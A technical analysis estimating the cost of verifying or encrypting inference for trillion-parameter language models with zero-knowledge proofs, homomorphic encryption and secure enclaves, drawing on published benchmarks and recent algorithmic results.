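Splitting a prompt across more GPUs shortens the wait but uses more GPU time per answer. Eight RTX 5090s finish BERT-Base 2.2 times as fast as one, but use 65 GPU-seconds instead of 17.8. The links between them carry 63 GB per second, compared with 450 in the H100 server. A provider with many customers would do better to give each GPU its own prompt. Eight cards could then finish an answer every 2.2 seconds on average, if they don't slow each other down.

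AEGIS runs 3.86 times faster on four GPUs than on one, while TurboFHE runs 2.4 times faster on four A100s than on one. But You and colleagues list AEGIS at 745 seconds for BERT-Base on a single A100, 30 times slower than TurboFHE. A slower program spends more time calculating between rounds of exchanging data, so it gains more from extra GPUs. AEGIS's speedup was also measured on longer inputs.

Engineers have also designed custom chips for encryption, but You et al. argue that GPUs have the advantage of being programmable and widely available. Amdahl's law applies to encryption chips too. Bootstrapping took about a third of Jayashankar et al.'s Llama run, so a chip that sped up only bootstrapping 100-fold would make the whole run about 1.5 times faster.

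### Encryption with built-in matrix multiplication

Terrazzo uses the GL encryption scheme, which multiplies matrices directly, without the rotations that CKKS needs. Shokri and Tsoutsos explain that GL's ciphertexts and keys are so large that a simple GPU version would need terabytes of GPU memory even for a small language model.

Terrazzo fits on a 32 GB gaming card by processing ciphertexts in independent slices. It converts the data to a more compact form before softmax and similar steps. It also keeps the weights at their ordinary size, avoiding the 110-fold expansion that Gong and colleagues describe.

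Terrazzo takes 7 seconds per input on an RTX 5090, for a batch of 256, and 29.98 seconds on an A100. Shokri and Tsoutsos report that the A100 result is 2.2 to 20 times faster than earlier systems on the same GPU. TurboFHE, which came out two months later, takes 24.6 seconds on an A100 and can process a single input.

On the RTX 5090, Terrazzo is 2.5 times faster per input than TurboFHE. Moving from the A100 to that card made Terrazzo 4.3 times faster but TurboFHE only 1.4 times. The RTX 5090 has 5.4 times the A100's integer speed but slightly less memory bandwidth. This suggests integer arithmetic limits Terrazzo, while memory traffic limits TurboFHE. If so, faster integer units would help GL more than CKKS.

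### Do the new Fourier algorithms help?

Both proofs and encryption use the number-theoretic transform (NTT) to multiply polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients term by term takes 4.3 billion multiplications. An NTT turns each polynomial into a list of values, a program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and an inverse transform turns the result back into a polynomial. Each transform takes on the order of n log n steps for n coefficients, or about a million at this size.

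In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm for the ordinary Fourier transform that takes slightly fewer than n log n steps. A later improvement, *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026), brings the number down to the order of

n × (log n)^0.99698

For n = 2^16, log n is 16, and the formula gives a saving of 0.8 percent. Such formulas leave out constant multipliers, which are usually larger for a more complicated algorithm.

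OpenAI's November result is much stronger. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that it proves a certain kind of exact algorithm needs at least on the order of n × √(log n) steps, and that algorithms can come arbitrarily close to this power of the logarithm. For n = 2^16, replacing log n = 16 with √16 = 4 would save at most a factor of four, again ignoring constant factors. If the NTT took half the time of an encrypted run, this would make the whole run at most 1.6 times faster.

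The theorem covers complex numbers, so it doesn't settle what is possible for the NTT, which works modulo a prime. *Computing faster with a full memory* (2026) notes that the NTT also uses only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. An exact formula of this kind may still hold modulo a prime if the finite field has counterparts of the formula's fixed numbers. If those counterparts exist only in a larger field, each multiplication takes several multiplications in the original field, which could cancel the saving.

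In one respect, the NTT suits faster Fourier algorithms better than floating-point arithmetic does. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) proves that a Fourier algorithm can beat n log n by a large factor only if it can also magnify small errors. That could be a problem in floating point, but an NTT has no rounding errors to magnify.

Fewer multiplications might not save any time on current GPUs, where Xia and colleagues found that memory access was the limit. A faster NTT would not speed up provers based on sumcheck and elliptic curves, such as zkLLM. OpenAI's new algorithms for multiplying integers and matrices are not yet practical, according to summaries that the blogger thezvi quotes in *New Math from OpenAI*.

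### Do AI's discoveries weaken the security?

The systems described so far rely on a few problems being hard to solve. Elliptic-curve commitments rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, and hash-based ones on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. CKKS relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If AI found a much faster way to solve one of these problems, dishonest provers could forge proofs or servers could read encrypted prompts.

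In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers had assumed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The new algorithm for 3-SAT takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

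Someone could write an attack on SHA-256, a standard hash function, as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula would have more than 100,000 variables. Even an algorithm that took only 2^√n steps for n variables would need about 2^316 steps, while finding two inputs with the same hash by trial and error takes about 2^128. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis therefore doesn't provide a practical attack by itself. Cryptographers choose key sizes based on the best known attacks on each problem, not on the hypothesis.

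An August result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* concerns the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given point. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, even finding a lattice point whose distance is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible is as hard as 3-SAT.

This is evidence of hardness, but it adds little support for the security of CKKS. The factor is only 1.03 for n = 65,536, while lattice encryption relies on problems that allow a much larger error. Nobody has proved this kind of hardness for those problems.

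In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their AI models had found cryptographic weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. Until cryptographers outside the labs can study the findings, it is too early to assume that all the schemes used here are unaffected.

If attacks on lattices improved moderately, CKKS users could double the length of the polynomials to 131,072 coefficients. Each transform would take 2.1 times as much work, but each ciphertext would hold twice as many numbers, so the work per number would rise by only about 6 percent if the server could fill the ciphertexts. It would rise more for short prompts, and each ciphertext and key would take at least twice as much memory. If discrete logarithms became easy to compute, provers would have to stop using elliptic curves, but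 the fastest new provers with published designs, such as Sable, already use hashes.

If someone later breaks the cryptography, an auditor can still rely on a proof checked before anyone could forge it, but a server that has stored a customer's encrypted prompts, perhaps for years, could then decrypt them.

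## Scaling the measured costs to a trillion parameters

The largest models measured so far have 401 billion parameters for proofs, 397 billion for enclaves and 8 billion for homomorphic encryption. A trillion parameters is about 2.5 times the size of the first two and 125 times the size of the third. The estimates below are rough bounds because the hardware, input lengths and software behind them differ. noze gives a similar caution about two published proof speeds, 53 tokens per second for Attestable on an H100 and 150 seconds per token for another prover on one CPU core. Attestable's speed is about 8,000 times higher, but that ratio doesn't measure progress because the models and hardware also differ.

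The estimates cover the trillion-parameter example, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, and a dense model that uses all its trillion parameters for every token. A typical dense transformer with L layers and a width of D has about 12 × L × D² weights, so a model with 128 layers and a width of 25,600 has about a trillion. For a 2,048-token prompt, the dense model needs 4.1 × 10^15 operations (2 × 10^12 × 2,048), 31 times as many as the example. At its peak rate, an A100 would take about 13 seconds to perform them, compared with 0.4 seconds for the example.

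### Proofs: scaling up zkLLM

zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model. If the time grows in proportion to the parameters, the estimates are:

- Dense model: 803 × 1,000/13 = 61,800 seconds, or about 17 hours
- 32 billion active parameters: 803 × 32/13 = 1,980 seconds, or 33 minutes

The 17-hour estimate could be too high, because much of zkLLM's time depends on the number of layers times the width, which is only 16 times larger in the dense model. Multiplying the 803 seconds by 16 gives 3.6 hours. The estimate could instead be too low, because the 803 seconds may not include computing the witness. At the speed implied by Xia and colleagues' timings, about 2 × 10^10 multiplications per second, the dense model's witness would take another 28 hours. The plausible range for one A100 is therefore about 4 hours to nearly two days.

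The 33-minute estimate is much too low for the example because it is based on only 32 billion weights. A 2,048-token prompt uses nearly all the experts, and the prover has to open its commitments to every weight it uses. In Xia and colleagues' tests, this took about 12 seconds for a layer with 0.2 billion weights, regardless of input length. A trillion weights would take 5,000 times as long, or about 17 hours. With zkLLM, the mixture-of-experts design would avoid most of the arithmetic but hardly any of the work of opening commitments.

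### What the other 968 billion weights add

Attestable's model has 31 billion parameters, close to the 32 billion active parameters in the example. At 53 tokens per second, a 2,048-token prompt takes 39 seconds, or about 40 when scaled to 32 billion parameters. The prover would still have to account for the rest of the trillion weights. Attestable hasn't published enough to show how long that would take, but results from two other provers allow a rough estimate.

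One is Sable, which Solberg timed on one sequence of 4,096 tokens and on four, so the fixed time can be separated from the time added by each sequence. The dense Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds for one sequence and 253 for four. Each extra sequence therefore took about 53.5 seconds, which leaves 39 seconds of fixed time. The same calculation for the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model gives 32 seconds per sequence and 52 seconds of fixed time. If all the fixed time is spent on the weights, it comes to 1.2 to 1.7 seconds per billion parameters, or 20 to 29 minutes for a trillion.

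At those rates, Sable would take about 34 minutes for a 2,048-token prompt on the dense model and about 31 minutes on the example. The times are close, even though the dense model does 31 times as much arithmetic, because a single prompt is too short to spread out the work on the weights. Solberg prices the 92.5-second proof at 6.4 cents, so half an hour on the same card would cost about $1.25.

FlashProve's results imply a lower figure. It took 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 prompts with 1,024 tokens each, including all its work on 401 billion weights. Even if all of that time grew with the total number of weights, a batch of the same size on a trillion-parameter model would take 9.3 minutes. A 2,048-token prompt's share of that would be 46 seconds, or 37 seconds if the time grew with the active parameters instead. The current version can't handle a prompt that long, so these figures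 also assume that doubling the length limit adds little work.

FlashProve would take about 97 minutes to commit to a trillion-parameter model's weights in advance, compared with 39 minutes for its 401-billion-parameter model. zkLLM would take around 21 hours. Either time is acceptable for a model that stays in service for months.

Memory is a more serious limit. FlashProve needs about 260 GB of server memory, according to Solberg, and the 4-bit weights take up around 200 GB of that. With the example's 8-bit weights, it would need roughly 1.1 TB. It also has to pass the weights through the GPU, which takes 18 seconds per pass for 1 TB at 55 GB per second. This matters little for a large batch but would account for much of the time for one prompt.

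The routing proof should be small. For each token, the prover has to show that the eight chosen experts had the highest scores of the 384. Comparing every score with a threshold takes 47 million comparisons for the whole prompt (2,048 × 60 × 384), while zkLLM needed more than 800 million lookups for softmax in one layer of a 13-billion-parameter model. The experts' own computation is more awkward to prove because it is split into 69,120 separate matrix products, each with only about 43 tokens on average. A simple prover would pad each product to 64 tokens, which would increase the work by half.

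Another approach avoids most of the work on the weights by proving only a sample of the computation. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the server runs its usual floating-point model and commits to the intermediate values, and the prover later proves randomly chosen blocks. The number of samples depends on how much cheating the verifier will tolerate, not on the model's size. The default of 315 samples catches a provider that gets at least half of the computation wrong, while catching one that gets at least a tenth wrong takes 2,073. Even if each of the 315 samples required a whole expert matrix of 14.7 million weights, the prover would open fewer than 5 billion of the model's trillion weights.

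This is promising for detecting a provider that swaps in a smaller model. But under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. The measurements so far are also small in scale. A proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. On a live server running a 30-billion-parameter mixture model, Song timed only one part of the proof, with public weights.

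### The DeepSeek-V3 framework

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) presents a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Wang converted the whole model to integers, which expanded it from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. But the paper gives proving times only for selected components with a 24-token input, not for a complete layer or pass.

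The framework cuts each operation into small pieces and proves them separately. It then merges the proofs in pairs until one remains, which is 32 to 36 KB and takes about a third of a second to check. On a desktop workstation, it took 41 minutes to prove the choice of experts in one layer, 11 hours to prove one softmax, and about 57 hours to prove a single matrix product with 3.7 million weights.

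About 95 percent of those 57 hours went into proofs about the weights, which Wang says the prover can reuse. DeepSeek-V3 has as many weights as 183,000 matrices of that size. At the same speed, this workstation would take more than 1,100 years to prove all of them once, and nearly 1,700 years for a trillion weights. Reuse also needs care because the check combines the matrix entries using a random number, and a prover that knew the number in advance could choose a wrong result that passes. A safe version might have to repeat some of the work on the weights whenever the number changes.

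Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster. Even a thousandfold speedup would leave more than a year of work on DeepSeek-V3's weights, though that work could be split across many machines. The framework shows how to express such a model as a proof, but FlashProve's measured run on 401 billion parameters is much better evidence of what is practical.

### Encryption: 79 minutes per token, or 2.5

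Park and colleagues estimated 33 seconds per output token for Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s. Scaling in proportion to the parameters gives:

- Dense model: 33 × 1,000/7 = 4,700 seconds, or 79 minutes per token
- 32 billion active parameters: 33 × 32/7 = 151 seconds, or 2.5 minutes per token

A 500-token answer would take 27 days on the dense model, or 21 hours counting only the active parameters. The dense estimate is probably too high, because bootstrapping time depends more on layers times width than on parameter count. If all the work scaled that way, each token would take 14 minutes. The team's later slides report one second per token on newer cards, which scales to 2.4 minutes per token for the dense model.

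The figures for active parameters hold only if the server can skip the experts it doesn't need. Under encryption it can't, because the router's scores are ciphertexts that only the customer can decrypt. The server can turn the scores into 384 encrypted weights, of which eight are above zero, and multiply each expert's output by its weight. But it can't tell which weights are zero, so it has to run all 384 experts. It can avoid this only if somebody tells it which experts to use or the customer's computer takes part in the calculation.

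Running every expert could make the example model slower than a dense model of the same size, because the server has to evaluate polynomials on all the intermediate values that go through an activation function and bootstrap many of them. The experts together produce 60 × 385 × 2,048, or about 47 million, of these values per token, compared with about 13 million for the dense model.

*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this work by choosing an expert's weights before using them. The server multiplies each expert's weights by an encrypted 0 or 1 and adds the results, which gives an encrypted copy of the chosen expert's weights. It then runs only that expert, with the customer's computer helping at each step. On a small model, going from 32 to 128 experts raised the running time by 24 percent, from 2.04 to 2.52 minutes, while an earlier method took 178 percent longer.

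The method still has to go through every expert's weights. It also picks one expert per token, and the example would need eight separate selections because each expert has its own activation function. The largest model Shen and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters and 128 experts, and took 12 minutes for eight tokens on a fast local network. They didn't test 256 experts because they ran out of memory.

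### Revealing the experts, or asking the customer to help

Telling the server which experts to use would bring the computation back to that of 32 billion parameters, but it would also reveal a lot about the prompt. There are about 2^53 ways to choose 8 experts from 384, so the choices in 60 layers could carry up to 3,200 bits per token, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 160,000 takes about 17 bits. The choices are correlated, so they carry less than the maximum, but that can still be enough to identify the token. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) cites work that reconstructed much of a text from expert choices alone. In the paper's own test on DNA sequences, the number of tokens sent to each expert was enough to identify the source organism from 16 possibilities 55 percent of the time.

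*CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) hides the router's choices by giving every expert the same number of tokens. The customer's computer and the server each hold a share of the data and work together. They add dummy tokens to experts that get too few, and drop the tokens with the lowest router scores from experts that get too many. This was 2.8 to 3.5 times faster than running every expert on every token, and kept 99.2 percent of the original accuracy on average. The largest model tested had 16.4 billion parameters.

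For the example's prompt, each expert would process about 43 tokens (2,048 × 8/384), which is hardly more work than ordinary routing. But when the model writes its answer one token at a time, every one of the 384 experts must process at least one real or dummy token. The saving therefore disappears while the model is writing, which is most of the time the customer spends waiting.

In CipherGenome, the customer's computer handles the routing, attention layers and activation functions. The servers only multiply encrypted numbers by the experts' weights, so they need no bootstrapping or polynomial approximations. Processing 1,024 tokens with a 15.1-billion-parameter DNA model took 6.85 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds on the same GPUs without encryption. Using fewer bits per expert weight reduced the encrypted time to 5.03 seconds. Encryption therefore slowed the model by a factor of about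 4 to 5, instead of thousands.

The servers still see how many tokens each expert receives. Padding every expert in a layer to the same token count reduced the accuracy of the organism test from 55 to 9 percent, close to the 6 percent expected by chance, and raised the time from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds.

In the trillion-parameter example, the customer's computer would have to hold about 8 billion weights and do a quarter of the arithmetic. Yang and Liu's formula for network traffic, with 48-bit uploads and 24-bit downloads, gives about 43 MB per token. The 2,048-token prompt would generate 88 GB of traffic, which would take nearly 12 minutes over a 1-gigabit connection. Each output token would also need 120 consecutive exchanges with the servers, adding 2.4 seconds of waiting if each exchange takes 20 milliseconds.

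Yang and Liu assume that the experts' weights are public. This suits a customer who wants to run an open model such as Kimi K2.6 on rented machines. A company with a secret model couldn't use the method as it stands, because it would have to give its customers the router and attention weights.

### The cost of encryption with no help from the customer

The fastest measured run of Llama-3-8B, by You et al., took 94.5 seconds on one H100 for about 128 tokens. Scaled linearly to a trillion parameters, the same run would take 3.3 hours. A 2,048-token prompt would take at least 16 times as long, or 52 hours, which would cost about $105 at $2 per GPU-hour.

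An H100 running at half its peak rate would need about 0.004 seconds to compute the weight layers of the same 8-billion-parameter run without encryption, so the overhead is about 23,000-fold. The overhead would be similar for a dense trillion-parameter model if both times grew in proportion. For the example model, it would be 31 times higher, or about 700,000-fold, because the encrypted run has to use all trillion weights while the ordinary run uses only 32 billion.

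Storage would also be a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 982 GB for the encoded weights of their 8-billion-parameter model, which scales to 123 TB for a trillion parameters. A server could keep the weights on disk, but reading them at 10 GB per second would take 3.4 hours, the same time as the calculation for a 128-token prompt.

### Enclaves: a few percent, up to one server

NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent for Qwen 3.5 397B, and Khan and colleagues measured up to 11.1 percent. With an 11.1 percent loss, the same work takes 12.5 percent longer, so the overhead factors run from 1.01 to 1.125. The example model's 1 TB of weights would fit on eight B200s in one server, where those measurements should be a reasonable guide. The overhead measured on an H100 was 17 microseconds per layer. At that rate, the model's 61 layers would add about one millisecond to each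 step, or 5 percent of a 20-millisecond step.

The dense model would also fit in one server. The server would have to start more layers, but each involves far more arithmetic, so the percentage loss would probably be smaller when the server is busy.

The measurements cover at most eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Kimi K3's 2.8 TB of weights would need at least two B200 servers, and the overhead of protecting the traffic between them would depend on how the provider divides the model. If each server holds half of the layers of the trillion-parameter example, a 2,048-token prompt sends only 29 MB from one to the other, which takes 3 milliseconds over a 10 GB/s secure channel.

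Spreading the experts over many servers is much harder. Each token's numbers then have to travel to as many as eight experts and back in each of 60 layers, which adds up to as much as 28 GB per prompt at 16-bit precision. One secure channel would need 2.8 seconds to transfer this, compared with 0.6 seconds over an ordinary 400-gigabit link. Eight secure channels used at once could cut the time to 0.35 seconds. These times are calculated from link speeds, and none of the tests covers several servers or racks.

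### The improvement each technique needs

A zero-knowledge proof requires compute on top of the ordinary run. The proof can use up to nine times the run's compute if the total must stay within ten times the ordinary amount, or a tenth of the run's compute if the total can rise by only 10 percent. An encrypted run or a run in an enclave replaces the ordinary run, so it can use at most 10 or 1.1 times the ordinary amount to meet the same limits.

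FlashProve's overhead was 72 to 94 times, depending on the load. In the trillion-parameter example, it would stay in that range if proving time scaled with the active parameters, but would reach nearly 120 times if it scaled with all the weights. The estimates for the dense model use Sable's measured overhead of 50 times for 4,096 tokens and the scaled time of 34 minutes for 2,048 tokens. That time is about 70 times as long as running the integer model. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so a proof that hides the weights could take longer.

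| | Zero-knowledge proof | Encryption, server alone | Encryption with the customer's help | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest measured model | 401 billion, mixture | 8 billion, dense | 15.1 billion, mixture | 397 billion, mixture |
| Estimated overhead factor, trillion-parameter example | 70–120 | 700,000 | 4–5, if the network keeps up | 1.01–1.125 |
| Estimated overhead factor, dense model | 50–70 | 23,000 | Not estimated | Probably lower than for the example |
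| Binding limit | Work on all the weights, prompt length | Running every expert, storage | Network traffic, public weights | Trust in the hardware, no tests beyond one server |
| Speedup needed for an occasional audit | None, but needs support for longer prompts | None for short tests, but needs about 120 TB of storage | None for open models | None |
| Speedup needed for every answer within 10 times normal cost | 8–13 times (dense: 6–8) | 70,000 times (dense: 2,300) | None | None |
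| Speedup needed for every answer within 10% extra cost | 700–1,200 times (dense: 500–700) | 640,000 times (dense: 21,000) | 3–5 times | None in most tests, 1.02 times in the worst |

A zero-knowledge proof or a secure enclave can show an auditor which model produced an answer. Homomorphic encryption only lets the auditor keep test questions secret from the company, which could still run a different model on them.

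A provider could keep proof costs to 10 percent of inference costs without a 700-fold speedup by proving only a sample of its answers. At an overhead of 70 to 120 times, that sample would be one answer in every 700 to 1,200. The auditor should collect enough of these answers to fill a batch, because if the work on the weights dominates, proving twelve 2,048-token prompts together would take about as long as proving one. Proving one could take up to 9.3 minutes of GPU time, which falls to about 46 seconds per prompt in a batch of twelve.
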